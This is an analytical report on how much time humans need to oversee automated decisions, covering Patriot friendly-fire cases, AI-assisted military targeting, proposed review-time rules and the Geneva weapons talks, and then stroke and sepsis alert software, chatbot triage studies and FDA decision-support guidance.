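John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

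Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed that policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to direct each engagement.

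The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into how an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

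Several earlier failures had made the jet look hostile. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, so broadly that a descending jet fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

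The ministry lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

The ministry's summary says the crew launched the missile but not which mode they were using. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as largely automatic. It is therefore unclear whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it.

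### What a veto required

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Viteznik puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds and concludes that the operator was effectively a witness. The inquiry's figure is more reliable because its members had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the American investigators.

To veto the shot, an operator had to notice the track, doubt the symbol, find evidence against it and then halt the launch. Halting the launch would probably have taken a few seconds, but finding the evidence was much harder, and a minute was perhaps not long enough. The symbol and the missing reply both pointed to a missile. The second code might have contradicted them, but nobody had loaded it, and asking headquarters meant passing a message through another battery.

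The crew could also have waited. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting too long could have killed the crew. They had about a minute to act, but Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", which encouraged them to act well before then.

Their training had other gaps. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the Army's own investigators, who criticised the training as rote drills and judged the system too lethal for crews with so little training. The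 general who commanded the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The system's accuracy also made its errors hard to suspect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, according to the Defense Science Board. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. That is one mistaken engagement per 20,500 sorties, but there were so few enemy missiles that almost one engagement in five was a mistake. An operator who saw only the alerts that led to a shot would have found the system right most of the time and had little reason to expect the next alert to be wrong.

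The automation worked against ballistic missiles as the Army had intended. Patriot successfully engaged at least eight of the nine that threatened areas it was defending, and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. The board still recommended giving operators more control, because the protocol was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

### A pause that did not work

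After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, a person now had to approve firing rather than veto it.

Later in the war, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

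The pause gave the officer time to think, but he did not know or had forgotten that ending it would fire a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, though ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications but, by his account, has not lengthened their training much.

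### Twenty seconds for each target

A military usually sets its own deadline when it plans a strike on a building or a person. A mobile launcher may drive away, but most buildings will still be there after another hour of checking.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, software that marked suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the magazine's wider findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" early in the war and that there was evidence Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

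The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The rules may require this even if some officers ignored them, and one officer's estimate does not show how long approvals usually took.

If the officer's description is accurate, the check could not have caught the most important errors. Suppose Lavender marked 100 men and was wrong about ten of them. Confirming that all 100 were men would not save any of those ten. To find them, the officer would have had to re-examine why the software marked each man.

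If that took half an hour, each target would need 90 times as much time as a 20-second approval. The military could have provided that time by assigning more analysts or striking fewer targets a day, so the 20-second limit was a choice. Later review would not help the people killed by mistake, although it might prevent further errors.

According to Keating, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran with the help of Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir. One of the strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. The likely cause was outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role remains in question.

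A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This rate does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war. If old data caused the strike, even a long review could have failed unless the reviewer asked when someone had last checked what the building was. Palantir has since changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

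### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a case in which bad information seems to have mattered more than a lack of time. According to Keating's summary, the American military was preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. This belief came from an intelligence report, by an analyst who had used AI, that was "entirely false" about the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

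The analyst, who was a human check on the AI's output, missed the error, and so, at least at first, did everyone who relied on the report to plan the operation. People probably had several chances to examine the claim between the report and the boarding, and nothing in Keating's summary suggests that anyone had only seconds to do so. But people who received the finished report may not have known which parts came from AI or what evidence supported them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

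CNN did not report what caught the error in time. It may have been a careful reviewer, new intelligence or luck, so the case is weak evidence that human review works. It is better evidence for the value of a slow operation that someone can still call off. Aircraft take time to reach a ship, and commanders can recall them. If the military had fired a missile instead, discovering the error at the same moment might have been too late.

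### What American policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and its policy section sets no minimum time for a decision.

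The directive does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request further input from the operator. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. A display that met this requirement might have warned the officer in the F-18 case what his order would do.

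The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve a weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. It exempts some human-supervised systems, including those that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle otherwise. The exemption covers only weapons that target objects rather than people. It fits the Trophy vehicle-defense system well, because a crew cannot veto an interception that takes milliseconds.

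"Appropriate" judgement is open to very different readings. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the American delegation to the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. The delegation added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. On this view, a 20-second rubber-stamp approval could fall short, while a weapon that fires without approval for each shot could comply if people had thought hard enough about its design and use. Hawley writes that an older requirement for "positive human control" of air defences was similarly vague, and in practice sometimes meant little more than having a "warm body" at the controls.

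On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite, particularly changes that would compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

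Congress may set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft Senate defence bill that would regulate autonomous weapons and require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. The Army found a loss of such skills among Patriot officers. The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive, and neither set of rules is certain to pass.

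### A five-second minimum

To reduce this vagueness, Viteznik proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Congress would set the minimum in law, and the armed forces could require a longer wait where a mistake would be hard to reverse, many civilians were nearby or the target was hard to identify.

She starts from the premise that situation awareness takes time to build. Good training and screens help only if the operator has time to use them. She also argues that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is so vague that an operator could comply by scanning a recommendation and approving it. Communication lags already slow some American systems, and supervisors of air defences such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis get a few seconds to intervene, so a delay would not be entirely new.

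The figure of five seconds comes from two kinds of research. In studies of drivers taking over from automation, people needed at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and they gained little more after about seven. In research on identifying friend and foe in combat, delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Viteznik therefore chooses five seconds, treating three as too short and ten as potentially harmful.

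The minimum would not apply to active protection systems, defences against rockets and mortars, or other interceptions of incoming munitions. Operational commanders could also waive it when they needed to. It would mainly govern attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when there is no urgent threat.

### What five seconds would change

The driver studies are a weak basis for the rule. Drivers can usually see the hazard itself, but an operator looks at a symbol and most needs to know whether it is right. Five seconds may be enough to see the symbol, and perhaps to understand the software's recommendation, but not to verify that the symbol is right.

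In Viteznik's opening example, a naval officer sees a recommendation, made with 94% confidence, to attack a boat. She has time to read the figure but not to ask whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat really comes from it. With five more seconds she could look at the screen again, but probably could not get an answer from anyone else.

The combat research does not support the upper limit very well either, because it concerned position data that reached people late. An operator who spends ten seconds studying a display that keeps updating still sees current positions, unlike one whose display is ten seconds old. Waiting is a disadvantage if the target moves or shoots back, but these experiments did not measure that disadvantage.

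The cases in this debate suggest that the proposed five-second minimum is too short. The Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down the Tornado. Viteznik claims only that such a minimum makes a solution possible, not that five seconds would have saved the jet. The minimum might not even have applied, because the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile and the proposal exempts interceptions of incoming munitions. In that case, the software's error would have removed the delay meant to let a person catch it. The reported 20-second approvals in Gaza would have met the minimum.

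The rule also measures elapsed time rather than attention. If the software recommended attacking all ten vehicles in a convoy at once, the operator would have five seconds to review them all, or half a second each. A stricter version could require five seconds for each target in turn, but the tenth attack would then have to wait 50 seconds. Five seconds also does not guarantee a decision, because a system that fires when the countdown ends can attack without the operator's approval while the operator is looking at another screen.

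A minimum review time would still have some value. Investigators could check it against the system's logs, which is hard to do with "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also prohibit engagements that begin the instant the software recommends them, giving operators time to catch some obvious errors, such as a target marker on their own base. It would barely hinder planned strikes, but those need a far longer minimum or a rule about what the reviewer has to check.

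### The case for machine speed

Viteznik accepts that the five seconds would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that attack without human delay. Supporters of faster automation believe this problem is already serious.

A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues for autonomy in operations where the difference in speed between attacker and defender settles the outcome, with people still making most decisions elsewhere. According to the piece, AI can reduce the time needed to observe and interpret a situation almost to nothing, but it cannot speed up a human decision in the same way, so the whole process runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. An enemy that removes the person can act far faster, which makes human review "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

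Its best evidence concerns cyberattacks and comes from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That time fell to a year in about 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. If the trend continues, a defender who waits for someone to review each repair will often be too late. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but does not cover cyber weapons, so it does not prevent defenders from making repairs without that review.

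The piece is more cautious about lethal force, but it questions the value of having a person review targets. If reviewers redo the machine's work, they lose most of the time it saved, and if they don't, it is hard to see what they contribute. This is a good argument against nominal approval, but reviewers can still usefully check the few facts most likely to be wrong, such as how old the information about a building is, without repeating the whole analysis.

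NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The revision envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, so human approval would give way to something closer to a veto. It states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

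The need for speed is a convincing reason to limit human control when an enemy's missile sets the deadline. It does not justify approving a planned strike in 20 seconds, because the enemy's rate of fire does not usually affect how hard it is to check a building on a target list. Commanders may face real pressure to hit many targets before the enemy can hide or disperse, but they are then accepting more mistakes in order to make more strikes, and they should have to defend that choice. Speed can also be dangerous between nuclear powers. If the response to the false report about the Chinese ship had run at machine speed, it might have been over before anyone found the error.

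### Two more years in Geneva

A country that slows its weapons down alone may be at a disadvantage, but a rule that bound all sides would reduce this problem. Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. An expert group had sent it a report containing "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol based on the report. The governments did not agree to this. According to Anews, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

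The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposed bans don't depend on how long an operator has to stop a weapon.

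An earlier text, which the expert group agreed in 2023, called on states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. A limit on duration restricts how long a weapon may search for targets but does not give an operator a minimum time to veto a target. The experts could add a minimum during the next two years, or require that a person always be able to intervene. But they work by consensus, so a single government that wanted to fight at machine speed could block either rule.

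## Medical triage: time limits that differ between patients

Patients in an emergency department each have their own deadline, unlike people connected to a collapsing grid, who all share one. Staff have to estimate all the patients' deadlines at once. *Triage* means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. There are usually more patients than free doctors, so seeing one person sooner often makes someone else wait longer.

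### Turning urgency into a waiting time

Emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand use the Australasian Triage Scale, which has five categories. Category 1 is for immediately life-threatening conditions, and category 5 is for chronic or minor ones. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* sets a maximum wait for each category and the share of patients a department should see within that time.

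| Category | Maximum wait for assessment and treatment | Share of patients to see in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (immediate) | 100% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 70% |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 70% |

A department can therefore meet its target for category 2 even if one in five of those patients waits longer than ten minutes.

These waits are chosen deadlines, used in place of physical deadlines that nobody can observe directly. In an older text on the scale, RNZCGP, New Zealand's college of general practitioners, assumes that exceeding the limits for categories 1 to 4 may affect the patient's outcome. The two-hour limit for category 5 is only a standard of service.

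A category is an estimate of the patient's intervention window, so it can be wrong from the start or go out of date. ACEM expects departments to have the staff and procedures to re-assess waiting patients and change their category if their condition changes. Suppose a nurse checks everyone every 30 minutes, and a man in category 4 starts bleeding internally just after a check. He may wait 30 minutes before anyone notices and another ten as a category 2 patient. That is 40 minutes in total, when the limit for someone in his condition is ten. More frequent checks would help, but if 30 people are waiting and each check takes two minutes, one nurse needs an hour to check them all.

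Software that monitors every patient's records could shorten that delay, but it can also rank patients in the wrong order. *Under-triage* means ranking patients as less urgent than they are, so the time for effective treatment may run out while they wait. *Over-triage* means ranking patients as more urgent than they are, which mainly harms those they are moved ahead of. Even when the ranking is right, patients can lose time if nothing happens until a clinician confirms it. A study that measures only one of these problems can make a system look better than it is.

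### Why stroke treatment loses value by the minute

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Some of the tissue beyond the clot, the *core*, dies within minutes. The tissue around it, the *penumbra*, stops working but survives for a while on blood from neighbouring vessels. The core grows into the penumbra until the artery reopens, so later treatment saves less tissue. Treatment still carries risks, including bleeding in the brain from clot-dissolving drugs, and eventually these outweigh the benefits for the average patient.

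Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug or pull it out through a thin tube (*thrombectomy*). The American Heart Association's 2026 guideline recommends the drugs within 4.5 hours for eligible patients, according to epocrates' *Acute ischemic stroke guideline* (2026). Some patients can get them later if their scans justify it. The usual limit for thrombectomy is six hours, but doctors can extend it to 24 for patients whose scans show enough living tissue to save. HCN's *Early Management of Patients with AIS* reports that the guideline also supports thrombectomy within 24 hours for severe strokes caused by a clot in the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

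Doctors time a stroke from when someone last saw the patient well, because often nobody knows when it began. If a woman goes to bed at 11 p.m. and wakes at 7 a.m. unable to move her arm, they count eight hours, even if the clot formed at 6:45. A scan may show that she still has plenty of time for treatment.

Many patients benefit from this flexibility. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 243 people who had thrombectomy at four Houston-area hospitals. A quarter of them had arrived more than eight hours after someone last saw them without stroke symptoms.

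Ambulance crews face a time limit too, because not every hospital can perform thrombectomy. Summarising the 2026 guideline in *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, Zachrison, Adeoye and Scott write that where hospitals work well together and transfer patients quickly, taking a patient straight to a distant hospital that can remove the clot has no benefit over stopping at a closer one that can give the drugs.

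### Two patients four hours after onset

Suppose two patients each had a stroke four hours ago, and in each the clot threatens 100 millilitres of brain tissue. The first, who has good blood flow from neighbouring vessels, has lost 20 ml, while the second has lost 80 ml.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue already dead | 20 ml | 80 ml |
| Tissue still alive | 80 ml | 20 ml |
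| Average loss so far | 5 ml an hour | 20 ml an hour |
| Time until all of it dies, at that rate | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| Cost of a 30-minute delay | 2.5 ml | 10 ml |

The six-hour limit would give both patients another two hours, which is an hour too long for the second patient and 14 hours too short for the first. In reality the core does not grow at a constant rate, and the first patient's supporting vessels could fail suddenly, so a good scan does not justify delaying treatment.

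The second patient's scan doesn't rule out thrombectomy either. Doctors used to exclude many patients with a large core, but HCN reports that the 2026 guideline no longer does, because some of them recover better with the procedure.

Software often makes these estimates. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* describes programs such as RAPID, which calculate the size of the core and the salvageable tissue from a scan within minutes. If the program overestimates the core, a doctor may withhold treatment from someone who still has time, and the patient would have no way of knowing.

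### Sepsis and the disputed first hour

*Sepsis* is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It leads to about 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international guideline for treating it. In *septic shock*, its most dangerous form, blood pressure falls so far that the organs get too little blood.

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, a summary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients who may be in septic shock and for those who probably have sepsis without shock. It rates the evidence for both recommendations as very low certainty. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they still suspect an infection.

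A well-known older estimate is much more definite. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* (2026) recounts that Kumar and colleagues found each hour of delay in treating septic shock was associated with 7.6% higher mortality. But this finding was observational, and doctors don't decide at random how fast to treat each patient.

Doctors' choices about whom to treat first can distort the measured effect of delay in either direction. Suppose 100 patients who look gravely ill get antibiotics within an hour and 30 of them die, while 100 who look fairly well wait three hours and ten die. Waiting seems to cut deaths by two thirds, even if all 200 would have done better with faster treatment. Delay can also look deadlier than it is. Frail patients with vague symptoms may get antibiotics late because their illness is hard to recognise, and they may be more likely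 to die however fast treatment begins. Researchers can adjust for differences that hospitals record, but not for a doctor's impression of the patient. It would also be unethical to measure the harm by asking doctors to withhold antibiotics from people in shock.

Treating shock at once is still sensible because delay could do so much harm. For a patient who may not have sepsis at all, the benefit of treatment within an hour is less clear, and unnecessary antibiotics can do harm, including side effects and resistant bacteria. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs an intensive care unit at the University of Minnesota, told CHEST Physician in *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that the new guideline gives doctors some latitude to run tests and reassess such patients.

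The hour starts when someone recognises sepsis, so a patient has no deadline until then. Developers of sepsis alerts want the hour to start sooner.

### Trials of stroke alerts

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether a program called Viz.AI could save time in stroke care. They used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which all the hospitals start without the software and switch it on one after another. The order was random except that the academic hospital went last. Viz.AI checked each scan for a blocked large artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, usually within five minutes. The team could then view the images and message each other in the same app.

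The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment for age, sex and severity, the software was associated with a reduction of 11.2 minutes. At the rates in the invented example, that would spare the first patient about 1 ml of brain tissue and the second nearly 4 ml.

The share of patients who could live independently afterwards did not change. Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, but an 11-minute saving seems far too small to explain such a drop. Chance or differences between the groups probably account for much of it. Because the trial included only patients who had thrombectomy, it measured delay but could not show how many strokes the software missed or how often it alerted the team unnecessarily.

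Another hospital's results suggest what those numbers might be. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (2023) reports that the software detected 96% of large blockages, but only 53% of its alerts were correct. Radiologists finished their reports about nine minutes sooner, yet patients did not get treatment any faster. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have hidden an improvement. Patients may also have been waiting for something other than the radiologist's report, in which case finishing it sooner would not have sped up their treatment.

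*Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 101 of the Houston patients, found that the time saved depended on how much staff engaged with the software. Each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a further 2.6 minutes saved, but the number of users made no clear difference. The messages may have helped teams work faster, or teams that already worked well together may have written more messages.

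The largest recent trial concerns slower decisions. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals that treated 21,603 stroke patients. The software analysed scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the others. Disability and overall mortality did not differ significantly. Patients could enter the trial up to seven days after their symptoms began, and the benefit probably came mostly from better prevention of further strokes. The trial is good evidence that software can improve care when doctors have time to consider its advice, but it provides little evidence about emergencies.

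### Trials of sepsis alerts

Results for sepsis are less consistent. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials in which alerts sped up treatment in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In the other, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

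A larger trial in children found no benefit. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), four American emergency departments introduced software that predicted which children would develop septic shock, using their records on arrival and after two hours. Among the 1,331 children in the analysis, 39.0% of those treated with the software in use received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% of the others. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement or a deterioration. Still, the software alerted rarely and staff described it as valuable and unobtrusive, so the result suggests that alerts can fail for reasons other than being too frequent.

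The 2025 SCREEN trial was much larger still, with 60,055 patients on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Instead of AI, its alerts used a simple rule that required at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards where the alerts stayed hidden. After adjustment for period and ward, however, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death.

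That benefit depends heavily on the adjustment. Some adjustment was needed because more wards had alerts later in the trial and the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients they treated. Patients on wards with alerts were also more likely to have a cardiac arrest call, start dialysis or catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. Wider use of antibiotics and other treatment may have caused some of this harm.

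The trial also found that, on wards where alerts were visible, nurses and doctors each acknowledged alerts for more than 70% of the patients who triggered them. Only 14.2% of those patients had a lactate test, one of the steps the alert suggested, within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% on the other wards. Some patients may not have needed the test. But staff evidently didn't always act on the alerts they acknowledged, so a hospital that counts acknowledgements could greatly overestimate how well its alerts work.

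Requiring a conversation may work better. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Gallo and colleagues of software that predicted which patients would deteriorate. A score above a set threshold triggered a meeting between a nurse and a doctor. Patients just above the threshold needed an escalation of care 10.4 percentage points less often than patients just below it. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical, so this is stronger evidence than an ordinary observational comparison, but it applies only to patients near the threshold.

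AI that ranks patients on arrival has less evidence behind it. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small language model, pairs of clinical notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits. It identified the more urgent case 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the difference in urgency was larger. Larger models may well do better, but a test on old records cannot show whether any child would have got treatment in time.

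### Chatbots that advise whether to go to hospital

Many people now ask a chatbot before they see a nurse. If it wrongly tells them to stay at home, no triage nurse can correct the mistake.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested it with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than three physicians had. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. But the odds of less urgent advice were nearly 12 times as high when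 a case played down the symptoms.

The 52% is much less reliable than it looks because it rests on only four cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two cases were of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, and the chatbot under-triaged 33 of the 64, including 28 about asthma.

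Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave six other models one version of each original case. Under the original instructions, the models had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions, and they under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter, the rate was 21%.

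The scale partly explains this. Its four options were staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Every free answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, which falls between the last two options, and the judges scored it as 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The difference between "today" and "now" matters a great deal for some patients, but the scale can't measure it because it has no option for same-day care.

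About 60% of the free answers also depended on information the model did not have. For example, a diabetic patient might be advised to check their blood sugar and go to hospital if it was high. This takes a minute or two with a meter to hand and may prevent a needless trip. But the chatbot relies on the patient to do it, and nobody follows up if the patient falls asleep or closes the app. In a waiting room, a nurse can check on someone who has gone quiet.

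Other tests found problems with how chatbots express urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of the answers that included a rating, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency. A hospital or app that reviewed only low-confidence answers would therefore have missed these dangerous errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot answered a vague question about dizziness with advice to rest, conditions for seeking urgent care and a request for more information. Each part may be reasonable, but a worried reader has to work out which one to follow first.

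### How the FDA treats time-critical software

A clinician has more training than a chatbot's user but may not have more time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the time available when deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software.

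Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. Criterion 3 requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Under Criterion 4, the professional must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails Criterion 3 | Mostly under Criterion 4, because the professional may be unable to review the reasoning |
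| Automation bias | Discussed under Criterion 3 | Discussed under Criterion 4 |
| What counts as "time-critical" | Unclear | Still unclear |
| Software for patients | Outside its focus | Outside its focus |

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that the FDA has widened the range of software that professionals can use without device regulation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) says the FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions is the same. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* calls the more permissive reading wrong, since several of the FDA's new examples still treat software for such decisions as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) likewise reports that the FDA moved its concern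 about automation bias to Criterion 4. The view that little has changed is more convincing, because software loses the exemption if it fails any of the four criteria.

The new position also makes more sense because a doctor with 30 seconds can't check the reasons for a recommendation, even if the screen lists them all. But the rule still doesn't provide a way to tell when a doctor has too little time. A doctor deciding about possible sepsis without shock has up to three hours, enough to read the reasons and order a test, while one treating a patient in shock may have to act immediately. A developer could measure how long clinicians take to check a recommendation and compare that with the time they have.

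Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device, such as the stroke program in the Houston trial, which the FDA had cleared. Software that analyses scans cannot qualify for the exemption in any case, so the time-critical rule matters more for programs that work from ordinary records, such as sepsis alerts.

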